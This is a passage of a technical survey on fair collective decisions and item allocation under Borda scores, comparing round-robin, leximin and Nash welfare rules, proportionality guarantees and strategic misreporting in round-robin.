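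2. Set each agent a target for after the next decision. The targets add up to (t + 1)(m − 1), differ by at most 1, and are never below an agent's credit. If the quotient stays the same, this means moving m − 1 more agents up to q + 1. If the quotient rises, every target is at least q + 1 anyway.
3. The targets exceed the credits by m − 1 points in total. By the counting lemma, some option brings every agent to her target.
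4. Online leximin may pick another option, but only one that is at least as good by the leximin comparison. That option cannot leave anyone below the new quotient, or leave more agents exactly at it, so the claim still holds.

Every agent therefore ends with a total score of at least T(m − 1)/n rounded down. This is never less than p(m − 1), so online leximin satisfies RRS, and therefore Prop1.

Round-robin guarantees the last agent points only for complete rounds of decisions, while online leximin's guarantee is rounded down only to the nearest whole point. With three agents and five options, online leximin guarantees every agent 2 points after two decisions, 8 after six and 9 after seven. The last agent in round-robin is guaranteed 0 points after two decisions and 8 after either six or seven.

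No rule can guarantee a constant smaller than 1, even offline. Kahana and Hazon show this with a single decision with n agents and n options, where each option is a different agent's last choice. Whichever option is chosen, one agent scores 0, while her proportional share is (n − 1)/n, which approaches 1 as n grows.

Online leximin is also easy to run because it compares only m options at a time. Optimising the whole sequence may be much harder. *Temporal Elections* (2024) proves that when agents only approve or disapprove of options, maximising the worst-off agent's total is NP-complete, even when the aim is one approved outcome per agent. A group that knows all its decisions in advance can still apply online leximin to them one at a time and keep the guarantee.

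#### A case where taking turns does better

Kahana and Hazon illustrate a drawback of deciding one step at a time with an example that has two agents, two decisions and nine options. Each agent ranks the options the same way in both decisions. One extreme option is worth 8 to Ann and 1 to Bo, the other is worth 1 to Ann and 8 to Bo, and the middle option is worth 4 to each.

Online leximin picks the middle option twice, for 8 points each. Round-robin picks each extreme once, for 9 points each. Offline leximin would also choose the two extremes. Online leximin does not, because the first one would leave Bo with only 1 point, and a later decision might not make up for that.

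### Maximum Nash welfare and a lone dissenter

Maximum Nash welfare can leave one agent much further behind. In an example from Kahana and Hazon, four agents make six decisions, always with these values:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 | Option 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Bo, Cy and Di, each | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Each agent's proportional share is 7.5. The rules give very different results:

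| Rule | Ann | Bo, Cy and Di, each | Times option 6 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Nash welfare, offline or online | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| Round-robin, Ann last | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Round-robin, Ann first | 14 | 20 | 4 |
| Offline leximin | 16 | 17 | 3 |
| Online leximin | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Maximum Nash welfare leaves Ann 1.5 below her share. Switching one decision to option 2 would raise her from 6 to 9, but it would take 4 points from each of the other three and lower the product from 162,000 to 158,184.

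Kahana and Hazon show that the shortfall grows with the number of agents, reaching (m − 3)/2 with n agents, n + 2 options and n(n − 1)/2 decisions of the same kind. Offline, the shortfall cannot exceed m − 1, because maximum Nash welfare satisfies Prop1. The rule also fails RRS. If the four agents make only four decisions, Ann gets 4, but her RRS is 5.

Nash welfare has a further weakness when the numbers come from rankings. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022) points out that the best option by this measure depends on where the scale has its zero, which is not true of the sum of scores or the lowest score. A ranking does not establish that a last choice is worth exactly 0. Suppose Ann values two options at 5 and 1, and Bo values them at 0 and 1. The products are 0 and 1, so the second option wins. Adding 1 to every value makes the products 6 and 4, so the first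 option wins.

### Groups that agree

The table also shows a weakness of leximin. Bo, Cy and Di make up three quarters of the group and agree about everything, but offline leximin gives them their favourite only half the time, and online leximin never does. Leximin compares individual totals, so three agents with the same ranking get no more weight than Ann alone.

Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026), in *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences*, measure this kind of unfairness without assigning fixed scores to ranks. They suppose that each agent accepts every option down to some cutoff in her ranking, and that the cutoff can differ between agents and decisions. A set of agents agrees in a decision if all of them accept some common option. If g agents agree in k decisions, then at least one of them should accept the winner in at least kg/n decisions, rounded down.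 They require the same winners to meet this condition for every possible choice of cutoffs.

If agents accept only their favourites, Bo, Cy and Di agree in all six decisions, so the standard entitles them to four. Both versions of leximin fail this standard, but round-robin meets it in this example whether Ann goes first or last.

Hazon and colleagues prove that, in general, round-robin misses the standard by at most s(n − s)/n decisions, rounded down, where s is the remainder of T divided by n. Their proof uses the fact that an agent's favourite is acceptable to her at any cutoff, so each of her turns counts for every set of agents she belongs to. The bound is zero, so round-robin meets the standard, when s is 0, 1 or n − 1, which is always the case with three agents. With ten agents and 15 decisions, round-robin misses the standard by at most two decisions.

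No rule can guarantee a smaller loss for all rankings, even when all the rankings are given in advance. *Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) had already shown that taking turns meets the corresponding standard for approval voting up to an additive constant. Leximin is therefore the better choice for a group that cares about its worst-off member, while round-robin better protects blocs of like-minded agents.

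### Max-Possible-Prop

With three or more agents, Max-Possible-Prop (MPP) conflicts with RRS under unrestricted valuations but not under Borda valuations. Under Borda valuations, each agent's RRS is the same fraction, pn/T, of her proportional share. Round-robin guarantees every agent that fraction, and an MPP outcome must give every agent the largest fraction possible, so such an outcome also satisfies RRS. Offline leximin satisfies MPP, so it has all the properties that Kahana and Hazon consider except full proportionality.

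No deterministic online rule satisfies MPP. Kahana and Hazon prove this with four agents and two decisions, each between the same two options, here the park and the cinema. Each agent's favourite option is worth 1 to her. The second decision comes in one of two versions.

| | Favourite in decision 1 | Decision 2, version X | Decision 2, version Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Park | Park | Park |
| Bo | Park | Cinema | Park |
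| Cy | Cinema | Cinema | Park |
| Di | Cinema | Cinema | Cinema |

Each proportional share is 1/2, so an outcome is proportional if every agent gets her favourite at least once. In version X, the group has to start with the park. Otherwise Ann and Bo both miss out the first time, and the second decision can satisfy only one of them because they disagree about it. In version Y, the group has to start with the cinema, because Cy and Di disagree later. Both versions have a proportional outcome, so MPP requires one in each, but the rule has to make the first choice before the version is revealed.

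### The rules compared

The next table shows what each rule guarantees under Borda valuations.

| Rule | Largest shortfall from the proportional share | RRS | Prop1 | MPP | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline round-robin | Below m − 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Online round-robin | Below m − 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Offline leximin | Below 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Online leximin | Below 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
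| Offline maximum Nash welfare | At least (m − 3)/2, at most m − 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Online maximum Nash welfare | At least (m − 3)/2 | No | Unknown | No | No |

### What equal stakes hide

Borda scores give a first choice the same value whether the group is picking a film or a place to live. All these guarantees are stated in terms of these scores, which may poorly reflect how much the agents gain.

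Suppose Ann and Bo make ten decisions with two options each, and always disagree. If Ann goes first, online round-robin gives each of them five favourites, which is the proportional share in Borda points. Online leximin does the same if the first tie goes to Ann. But suppose a favourite is really worth 1 in the odd-numbered decisions, which are trivial, and 100 in the even-numbered ones, which are vital. Ann then gets 5 and Bo gets 500, while the proportional share in real value is 252.5 each.

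Offline round-robin with the real values would give Ann 302 and Bo 203. So the gap between the two versions remains, but Borda scores don't show it because they leave out the information that the offline version uses.

The assumption is still reasonable for routine decisions, such as where friends eat each week. It need not hold exactly, because online round-robin guarantees most of an agent's RRS when her best-case values are close together. If the agents agree on which decisions are important, they can keep a separate rotation for each level of importance, and each agent then falls short by less than one turn at each level. This does not help if Ann considers a decision vital and Bo considers it trivial.

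Borda scores also assume equal steps between neighbouring ranks. Two Thai dinners beat one pizza and one sushi because a second choice counts for two thirds of a first choice. If Ann and Bo valued the Thai restaurant at only 0.5, two visits would give them 1 each, compared with 3 each from taking turns. Round-robin's guarantee depends only on the value of a first choice, so errors in the lower scores don't affect it, but they can remove leximin's advantage.

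### Other scoring rules

Kahana and Hazon leave general scoring rules for future work, but part of the answer follows from their arguments. If a first choice scores *a* points in every decision, the two versions of round-robin still coincide, and the largest shortfall is *sa*/*n*.

The counting lemma still holds if every option scores at least as many points as there are options ranked below it, because an agent who asks for x points then rules out at most x options. It can fail if some option scores less than that. With three options scoring 2, 0 and 0, there are 2 points to split, but if Ann and Bo have different favourites, no option gives each of them a point.

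*Optimal Voting* (2026) studies the related problem of choosing a single winner from rankings when the voters' utilities are independent random draws. For a large electorate, the veto rule, which elects the option with the fewest last places, is on average the best scoring rule for the worst-off voter. That voter's utility depends almost entirely on who ranks the winner last, so the finer distinctions in Borda scores add nothing useful. The result covers one vote with many voters and does not address how a small group should balance a long sequence of decisions.

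### Long sequences of decisions

Kahana and Hazon conjecture that for any number of agents and options, leximin becomes fully proportional once there are enough decisions. As stated, the conjecture is false for two agents and an even number of options. If Ann and Bo always have opposite rankings, every option is worth m − 1 to them together, which is odd when m is even. If T is also odd, their totals add up to an odd number, so one of them ends at least half a point below her share, however large T is. With an odd number of options, the share is a whole number, and both versions of leximin always reach it.

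For three or more agents, the conjecture is true of offline leximin. Imagine picking a random option in every decision. An agent then gets (m − 1)/2 per decision on average, while her proportional share requires only (m − 1)/n. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent random values strays from its expectation, the probability that she ends below her share is at most

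exp(−2T(1/2 − 1/n)²).

When n times this number is below 1, there is a positive chance that nobody falls short, so at least one outcome is proportional. Leximin satisfies MPP and therefore finds such an outcome. Twenty decisions are enough for three agents, twelve for four and eight for ten, whatever the number of options.

The argument does not apply to online leximin, which cannot search for the best whole sequence. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or counterexample for online leximin with three or more agents.

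## Borda scores over the items themselves

When each agent ranks all T items once, with scores from T − 1 down to 0, the value of a turn again depends on which item the agent receives. The offline and online versions of round-robin therefore give different guarantees, unlike when every turn is worth the same.

Suppose throughout that T = kn, so each of the n agents gets k items. An agent's scores add up to T(T − 1)/2, so her proportional share is k(T − 1)/2.

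### What each place is worth offline

The agent in place i can count on items at least as good as her i-th, (n + i)-th, (2n + i)-th best and so on. Her r-th best item scores T − r, so her guarantee is

(T − i) + (T − i − n) + … + (T − i − (k − 1)n) = k(T − i) − nk(k − 1)/2.

Subtracting her proportional share and replacing T with kn leaves

k((n + 1)/2 − i).

Agents in the front half of the order are therefore guaranteed more than their share, while those in the back half may get less. The last agent can fall short by k(n − 1)/2, which grows with the number of cycles.

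With two agents and six items, the scores are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each agent's share is 7.5. If Ann picks first and Bo ranks the items as she does, she gets 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 and he gets 4 + 2 + 0 = 6. Ann gains one point on Bo in every cycle because she picks before him. With 100 items, Bo could end 25 points short of his share of 2,475, a loss of about 1%, compared with 20% for six items. With n agents and T items, the last agent's largest shortfall is (n − 1)/(T − 1) of her share.

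### Reversing the order

Balanced alternation, which reverses the order after every cycle, removes this disadvantage when k is even. An agent who picks i-th in one cycle picks (n + 1 − i)-th in the next, so each pair of cycles guarantees every agent the same number of points. The n guarantees together include each score from T − 1 to 0 exactly once, so each guarantee is 1/n of the total, which is the full proportional share.

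For example, if Ann and Bo divide eight items in the order Ann, Bo, Bo, Ann, Ann, Bo, Bo, Ann, she is guaranteed at least 7 + 4 + 3 + 0 = 14 and he is guaranteed at least 6 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 14. Balanced alternation looks much better under Borda scores than under unrestricted valuations, where its maximin share guarantee is no better than round-robin's once there are 3n − 1 items.

If k is odd, the final cycle has no reversed cycle to offset it. The last agent can then be (n − 1)/2 points short, but this amount does not grow with the number of cycles. With six items, Ann is guaranteed at least 8 points and Bo at least 7.

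When k is odd and n is even, no procedure can give every agent a proportional share if all the rankings are identical. The agents' scores then add up to n proportional shares, so each agent would have to get exactly her share. But that share is k(kn − 1)/2, which is not a whole number because k and kn − 1 are both odd.

### When a proportional division exists

Darmann and Klamler show in *Proportional Borda allocations* that this is nearly the only obstacle once each agent gets at least two items. For an odd number of agents and an odd k, they replace three cycles of balanced alternation with a special sequence and use balanced alternation for the rest. The table shows what three agents are guaranteed when they divide nine items, where each agent's proportional share is 12.

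| Order of picks | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin: 1,2,3, 1,2,3, 1,2,3 | 8 + 5 + 2 = 15 | 7 + 4 + 1 = 12 | 6 + 3 + 0 = 9 |
| Balanced alternation: 1,2,3, 3,2,1, 1,2,3 | 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 | 7 + 4 + 1 = 12 | 6 + 5 + 0 = 11 |
| Darmann and Klamler: 1,2,3, 3,1,2, 2,3,1 | 8 + 4 + 0 = 12 | 7 + 3 + 2 = 12 | 6 + 5 + 1 = 12 |

A similar sequence for an even number of agents leaves no agent more than half a point short. Both sequences give each agent one turn per cycle, so they also satisfy EF1 for every additive valuation. Together with the result for balanced alternation, they cover every case with at least two items per agent.

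| Items per agent (k) | Number of agents (n) | Does a proportional division exist? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Only if everybody can get an item that scores at least (n − 1)/2 |
| Even | Any | Always |
| Odd, at least 3 | Odd | Always |
| Odd, at least 3 | Even | Not if all rankings are identical, but nobody need be more than half a point short |

With one item per agent, a computer can quickly check whether a proportional division exists by trying to match every agent with an acceptable item. If all the rankings are identical, one agent must get the worst item, which scores 0.

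In the last row of the table, a small difference between the agents' rankings often makes a proportional division possible. For two agents, any difference is enough unless there are exactly six items. With six items, Darmann and Klamler find four pairs of rankings for which no proportional division exists, including the pair where both rankings are the same. Suppose Ann ranks the items a, b, c, d, e, f, and Bo ranks them a, c, b, d, e, f. Each needs at least 8 points. Their combined score can reach 16 only if Ann gets b and Bo gets c, for 4 points each. Each then needs exactly 4 more points from the remaining items, which are worth 5, 2, 1 and 0, and this is impossible.

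Darmann and Klamler prove that a proportional division exists when the number of agents is even and at least four, half of them share one ranking, and each of the others has that ranking with one pair of neighbouring items swapped. In their result, the swapped pair is different for each of these agents, and the pairs start at consecutive ranks.

The right order of picks in these cases depends on where the rankings first differ, so someone has to see the rankings before picking starts. The order can also be uneven. For two agents whose rankings of ten items first differ in eighth place, Darmann and Klamler use the order 1,2,2,2,1,1,1,1,2,2. This gives both agents their proportional share in Borda points, but it would not guarantee EF1 if their real values differed from the Borda scores.

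### Eight items that arrive one at a time

In online round-robin, an agent may be assigned her k worst items, which are worth

0 + 1 + … + (k − 1) = k(k − 1)/2.

This is her pessimistic proportional share (PPS). It is (k − 1)/(T − 1) of her proportional share, a fraction that approaches 1/n as the number of items grows. Borda scores therefore give her a better guarantee than unrestricted valuations, under which she may get nothing however many items arrive.

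Borda scores over the items do not restore Prop1 or the round-robin share (RRS). Suppose Ann and Bo take turns receiving eight items, starting with Ann, who values the items as follows.

| | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 | g5 | g6 | g7 | g8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's score | 0 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Ann gets g1, g3, g5 and g7, for a total of 6. Her proportional share is 14, and adding g2, the best item she missed, would bring her only to 13, so the allocation fails Prop1. Her RRS is 6 + 4 + 2 + 0 = 12, twice her total, so it fails that standard too. Conitzer and colleagues prove that offline round-robin satisfies both standards for any order of turns.

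If Bo ranks the items as Ann does, he gets 22. If his ranking is the reverse of hers, he also gets 6, because his four worst items arrive on his turns. Swapping bundles would then give each of them 22, the same as under offline round-robin.

With two agents and an even number of items, Prop1 can fail only if there are at least eight items. With six, Ann gets at least 3, and adding her best item would bring her to at least 8, above her proportional share of 7.5. With three or more agents, Prop1 can already fail after three cycles. RRS can fail with two agents and four items, where Ann may get 1 although her RRS is 2.

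Another online rule can avoid these failures if the agents know T in advance. Kahana and Hazon's impossibility proofs do not apply, because they rely on an opponent who can choose any values, whereas every agent's Borda scores are known to run from T − 1 down to 0. The simulated turns of Neoh and colleagues require only such a list of values. Their method also works with any picking order, because no allocation it makes reduces what an agent can still count on. If the simulation uses balanced alternation and k is even, every agent gets their proportional share. When Ann and Bo rank the eight items identically, they get 14 each instead of 6 and 22.

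To use the method, an agent must be able to rank each arriving item against those still to come, which requires some idea of what they will be. For example, a football fan who knows which clubs will visit could do this without knowing the order.

### The highest expected total

Strict alternation, which is round-robin for two agents, performs better when the aim is a high total score. In *A General Elicitation-Free Protocol for Allocating Indivisible Goods*, Bouveret and Lang studied how an authority should order the picks without knowing the agents' preferences, and conjectured that strict alternation gives the highest expected total Borda score. Kalinowski, Narodytska and Walsh (2013) proved this for two agents in *A Social Welfare Optimal Sequential Allocation Procedure*. The proof assumes that every ranking is equally likely, that the two rankings are independent, and that both agents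 always pick their favourite remaining item.

Kalinowski and colleagues calculate expected scores one pick at a time, working backwards from the last item. For six items, their formulas give the following averages, converted here to scores from 5 to 0.

| Procedure | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation: 1,2,1,2,1,2 | 11.0 | 9.4 | 20.4 |
| Balanced alternation: 1,2,2,1,1,2 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 20.3 |
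| One agent after the other: 1,1,1,2,2,2 | 12.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Each item to the agent who ranks it higher | 10.4 | 10.4 | 20.8 |
| Online round-robin | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15.0 |

The result is a weak reason to prefer strict to balanced alternation. Reversing the order lowers the expected total by about 0.06 points and reduces the expected gap between the agents from 1.6 points to 0.7. In *Thou Shalt not Pick all Items if Thou are First*, Bouveret, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) call strict alternation "obviously not fair", even though it has the highest expected total.

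The difference between offline and online round-robin is much larger. Online, who gets an item does not depend on anyone's ranking, so each agent gets items of middling rank on average. As the number of items grows, the expected total score with n agents falls toward (n + 1)/(2n) of the offline total, which is three quarters for two agents and close to half for large groups.

For a particular pair of rankings, another picking order can still give a higher total. Kalinowski and colleagues give an example with six items in which Ann ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and Bo ranks them 1, 6, 2, 3, 4, 5. Strict alternation gives Ann 11 and Bo 6. If Bo has only the second turn and Ann has all the others, she gets 15 and he gets 4, so the total rises from 17 to 19, but Bo is left with a single item. According to *Welfare of Sequential Allocation Mechanisms for Indivisible Goods* (2015), the best possible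 total is at most twice that of strict alternation.

The theorem holds for any scoring rule whose scores fall by equal steps, but not for one that gives an agent's top few items equal scores and the rest 0. Kalinowski and colleagues leave the case of three or more agents open.

### Why use scores that may be wrong?

Borda scores require only a ranking. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aziz (2017), in *Fair Allocation with Diminishing Differences*, point out that people find it hard to put an exact number on an item they value for personal reasons, such as an heirloom. But a ranking does not settle every comparison between bundles. If an heir ranks four items w, x, y, z, she must prefer w and x to y and z, but she might prefer w and z to x and y, or the reverse. Borda scores treat w and z as equal to x and y, since 3 + 0 = 2 + 1.

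Balanced alternation produces exactly this split when two heirs both rank the items w, x, y, z. The first heir gets w and z, and the second gets x and y. In Borda points, both have their proportional share, but their real values may be quite different:

| Real values of w, x, y, z to both heirs | First heir gets | Second heir gets | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 3, 2, 1 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
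| 10, 9, 8, 0 | 10 | 17 | 13.5 |

In *Axiomatic and Computational Aspects of Scoring Allocation Rules for Indivisible Goods*, Baumeister, Bouveret and colleagues do not claim that such scores are close to people's real utilities. They start the scale at 1 instead of 0 because getting one's least favourite item is better than getting nothing. This choice matters when bundles differ in size. In an example from Darmann and Klamler, three agents all rank six items in the order a to f. One gets a, another gets b and e, and the third gets c, d and f. On a scale from 5 to 0, each agent gets exactly her proportional share of 5. On a scale from 6 to 1, the share is 7 and the agents get 6, 7 and 8, so the first falls short. Round-robin avoids this problem when T = kn, because each agent gets k items and raising every score by 1 adds k points to each bundle and to each proportional share.

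Bouveret and colleagues tested how well equal steps match people's tastes by asking 54 participants to rate ice-cream flavours from 0 to 100. Each participant rated 12 flavours drawn at random from a list of 62. The average rating fell fairly steadily from 91.4 for a participant's favourite to 5.3 for her least favourite, but the steps were larger near the top. The favourite was 14.8 points ahead of the second choice, while the last two flavours were only 4.9 points apart. Some participants' ratings also fell much faster than others'.

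The theorem on strict alternation assumes that rankings are independent, and the same experiment provides little evidence on whether they are. Bouveret and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from 0 for independent tastes to 1 for identical ones, and got 0.74. But on average, fewer than two participants saw each pair of flavours, and a pair that only one person saw counts as complete agreement. With so few comparisons, even independent tastes would give about 0.65.

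Segal-Halevi and colleagues replace equal steps with a weaker assumption, diminishing differences, under which the steps between neighbouring items never get larger further down the ranking. They prove that some division gives every agent a proportional share under all such valuations if and only if T is a multiple of n and every agent has a different favourite. When both conditions hold, balanced alternation finds such a division, even if k is odd. In their simulations with two agents and up to 16 items, the agents' real values rarely had diminishing differences, but balanced alternation's divisions were still almost always proportional by those values when there were many items or tastes varied widely.

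## Misreporting preferences

The guarantees so far assume that every agent picks what she likes best. An agent may do better by picking something else, or by submitting a false ranking if a computer makes the picks. A procedure is truthful, or strategyproof, if no agent can gain this way, whatever the others do. Online round-robin is truthful, but the offline version is not.

### Why the online version is truthful

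In the online version, the arrival order and the turn order determine which decisions an agent settles. Her utility also depends on the decisions that others settle, but her choices don't affect those, so she maximises her utility by picking her favourite option in each of her own. When items are being allocated, she has nothing to misreport, because she receives whatever arrives on her turns.

Borodin and Lueger prove that taking turns is fully strategyproof when voters only approve or disapprove of options. Several other online voting rules satisfy only a weaker version of strategyproofness.

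The argument holds only for additive valuations. Suppose Ann likes pizza best but gets nothing from eating it again the next week. If Bo will choose pizza next week, Ann may do better by choosing Thai food this week.

Preventing profitable misreporting also requires an order of turns that does not depend on what agents report. Under online leximin, which favours whoever has the least so far, an agent can gain by hiding that they like an option that will win anyway. Suppose Ann, Bo and Cy report which options they approve of each week, and all three like the park in week 1. In week 2, Ann wants pizza and the others want sushi. If all are truthful, they go to the park and then eat sushi. If Ann pretends in week 1 to like only the cinema, the park still wins, but she appears to have received nothing, so the rule chooses pizza in week 2.

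*Temporal Elections* shows that every deterministic rule that maximises the worst-off agent's total fails even a very weak form of strategyproofness, which forbids only lies that improve an agent's best or worst possible result. If every agent approves of at least one option each time, a suitable tie-breaking rule avoids the problem.

Finally, the agents must not make side deals. In the earlier example with two dinners, Ann and Bo would both gain by agreeing to choose the Thai restaurant each time.

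### Four items in the offline version

Suppose Ann ranks four items a, b, c, d and picks first, while Bo ranks them b, c, a, d.

| Turn | Ann picks truthfully | Ann takes b first |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Ann | a | b |
| 2, Bo | b | c |
| 3, Ann | c | a |
| 4, Bo | d | d |

Ann gets a and b instead of a and c, which is better for her whatever her exact values are. She can leave a until later because Bo prefers two other items to it.

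The trick requires Ann to know Bo's ranking. If Bo liked a best, he would take it on turn 2, and Ann would end with b and c. If all agents rank the items alike, none can gain by lying while the others report truthfully. An agent with only one turn can never gain by lying. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2021) note in *Allocating Indivisible Goods to Strategic Agents* that finding the best lie is NP-hard in general, although a computer can do it reasonably fast for any fixed number of agents.

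Bo loses item b because of Ann's lie, but he keeps his guarantees. The EF1 proof compares each of his picks with the items still available at that moment, so it holds however the others pick. The proofs for the round-robin share (RRS) and Prop1 also hold regardless of the others' picks. An agent who picks truthfully in the offline version therefore keeps all three guarantees, even if everybody else lies.

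### How much a lie can gain

If Ann values the four items at 100, 99, 1 and 0, taking b first raises her total from 101 to 199. Under round-robin, no single agent can more than double her utility by lying. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) extends this known result to groups, with a proof that also simplifies the single-agent case.

Because round-robin uses only rankings, the proof can count items instead of comparing values. It is enough to show that, for every r, lying gets Ann at most twice as many of her top r items as telling the truth does. Suppose Ann picks first and gets U of her top r items when she is truthful. She takes one of them on each turn while any remain, so all r are gone after U cycles.

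We compare two runs of the procedure turn by turn, one with Ann's true ranking and one with her lie. At any turn, an item is a leftover if somebody has already taken it in the truthful run but nobody has taken it in the lying run. We count the items Ann holds in the lying run plus the leftovers, ignoring any item given out after the first U cycles of the truthful run.

- On Ann's turn, the count rises by at most 2, for the item she takes and the item she leaves behind.
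- On a truthful agent's turn, it does not rise. If she leaves behind the item she took in the truthful run, she must have found a leftover that she likes better, so one leftover replaces another.
- After U cycles, the count cannot rise at all.

The final count is therefore at most 2U, and it includes all of Ann's top r items that she gets by lying. If she is not first in the order, the same argument applies from her first turn, because her lie cannot affect earlier picks.

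If c agents collude, each of Ann's c − 1 partners can add one more leftover per cycle. The final count is then at most (c + 1)U, so the colluder who comes first in the order can multiply her utility by at most c + 1. Huang and colleagues show that a whole group can come arbitrarily close to this factor when there are enough agents and items.

Colluders further down the order can gain more than this limit. In this example, based on one from Huang and colleagues, Ann picks first, then Bo, then Cy.

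| | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 102 | 101 | 100 | 0 |
| Bo | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cy | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If everyone picks truthfully, Ann gets g1 and g4, Bo gets g2, and Cy gets g3. If Ann instead takes g3 first, Bo gets g1, Cy gets g4, and Ann then gets g2. Her total rises from 102 to 201, and Bo's rises from 1 to 100. Bo picks truthfully in both cases, and his gain grows without limit as his value for g1 increases.

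When decisions are shared, even one liar can more than double her value, because she also benefits from what others choose. Suppose Ann's favourite options in three decisions are worth 11, 10 and 10 to her. If she claims decision 1, Bo claims decision 2 and Cy claims decision 3, and both choose options worth nothing to her. If she claims decision 2 instead, Bo claims decision 3 and Cy claims decision 1, and their favourite options there happen to be the same as hers. Her total rises from 11 to 31.

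The same pattern with n agents brings the gain close to a factor of n. The gain can never exceed n, because an agent who picks truthfully gets at least 1/n of the most value she could get from the goods still available on her first turn.

### When everybody is strategic

If all the agents may lie, it is natural to look at pure Nash equilibria, which here are sets of submitted rankings where no agent can gain by changing only her own.

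Offline round-robin always has a pure Nash equilibrium called the bluff profile. Every agent submits the same ranking, which lists the items in the order in which truthful agents would have picked them. In the four-item example, Ann and Bo both submit a, b, c, d. Ann gets a and c, as she would under truthful picking, but she no longer gains by taking b first, because Bo would then take a. The bluff profile always produces the same allocation as truthful picking, which is EF1.

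Other equilibria may be less fair. Amanatidis and colleagues claimed in 2021 that every equilibrium is EF1 under the agents' true additive valuations. In October 2026, they and Haris Aziz corrected this in *Revisiting the Fairness of Pure Nash Equilibria of Round-Robin*, with a counterexample in which three agents divide eight items.

| | a, b, c | x, y, z | p, q | Submitted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
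| Ann | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each | a, b, c, x, y, z, p, q |
| Bo | 8 each | 5 each | 2 each | x, y, z, a, b, c, p, q |
| Cy | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each | p, x, y, q, z, a, b, c |

Ann gets a, b and c, Bo gets x, y and z, and Cy gets p and q. Bo values his own bundle at 15 and Ann's at 16 even without the item he values most in it, so EF1 fails.

Bo still cannot gain by changing his ranking. If he takes b first, Ann takes c on her second turn, Bo takes x, and Cy takes y. Ann has no favourites left, so she takes z, and Bo gets q. His total is again 8 + 5 + 2 = 15. The example does not depend on Ann and Cy being indifferent. If Ann slightly prefers a, b and c to the rest, and Cy slightly prefers p and q, each already gets exactly those items and has no reason to change.

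#### What survives at every equilibrium

At an equilibrium, each agent still gets at least her RRS, both for items and for shared decisions, because reporting truthfully would have guaranteed it and no other report would give her more than the one she chose. The same argument applies to any share that depends only on her own valuation and that truthful reporting guarantees.

Prop1 needs a longer argument because it also depends on which items Ann misses. *Revisiting the Fairness of Pure Nash Equilibria of Round-Robin* proves it for items by considering what happens if she changes her ranking in a particular way. Let h be the value to Ann of the best item she misses at the equilibrium. She moves every item worth more than h to the top of her ranking, in the order in which she got them, and ranks the rest truthfully. She still gets all those items, and pairing off picks as in the EF1 proof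 shows that each other agent's new bundle is worth at most h more to her than her own.

Ann's equilibrium utility u is at least as high as her utility after this change. Adding up all n bundles therefore gives

u + h(n − 1)/n ≥ Propᵢ,

which is slightly stronger than Prop1. With two agents, everything Ann misses is in Bo's bundle. If that bundle is worth w to her, the inequality becomes u ≥ w − h, which is EF1. The counterexample therefore needed at least three agents.

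For larger groups, every equilibrium satisfies half of EF1, meaning that each agent values her own bundle at least half as much as any other bundle with one item removed. No fraction above 2/3 can be guaranteed for groups of every size. In the example that proves this limit, an agent holds k items worth 2 each to her and envies a bundle of k items worth 3 each. If she tries to take items from that bundle, the others' rankings make her lose at least three of her own for every two she gains. With k = 10, which requires 11 agents and 110 items, her bundle is worth 20 to her and the envied bundle is worth 27 after one item is removed, a ratio of about 74%. The best possible guarantee lies between 1/2 and 2/3, but its exact value is still unknown.

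#### Valuations that are not additive

In work on round-robin beyond additive valuations, Amanatidis and colleagues show that the bluff profile remains an EF1 equilibrium for cancelable valuations. For submodular valuations, an equilibrium may not exist.

The example has two agents and four items that form two matching pairs. Ann values any two items at 4 if they match and at 3 if they don't, while Bo values them the other way round. If one agent gets a matching pair, so does the other, so one of them always gets a bundle worth only 3 to them. Bo can prevent a match by taking the partner of Ann's first item. Ann can secure one by first picking an item from the pair that does not contain Bo's first choice. Therefore, whatever rankings they report, one of them can gain by changing theirs.

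Approximate equilibria still exist for submodular valuations. A version of the bluff profile gives every agent at least half of what she could get by changing her ranking. If every agent gets at least a fraction α of the most she could get by changing her ranking, the allocation is α/3-approximately EF1. For cancelable valuations that are also subadditive, it is α/2-approximately EF1.

### Do repeated changes settle down?

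An equilibrium is useful only if the agents can find it. *On the Convergence of Iterated Round Robin* (Lucet, Surugue and colleagues, 2026) studies a process in which agents start by reporting their true rankings, then revise their reports one at a time, each choosing the best response to the others' current rankings. The agents receive items only once none of them wants to revise.

This process can cycle even with two agents and four items. In the example below, each agent's true values run from 4 for her favourite item to 1 for her least favourite. The first row shows the true rankings.

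| Who has just changed | Ann's ranking | Bo's ranking | Ann gets | Bo gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | b, d, a, c | d, c, b, a | b, a (6) | d, c (7) |
| Ann | d, b, a, c | d, c, b, a | d, b (7) | c, a (4) |
| Bo | d, b, a, c | b, a, c, d | d, a (5) | b, c (5) |
| Ann | b, d, a, c | b, a, c, d | b, d (7) | a, c (4) |
| Bo | b, d, a, c | d, c, b, a | b, a (6) | d, c (7) |

Both agents are then back at their true rankings, and Ann has the same reason to lie as before.

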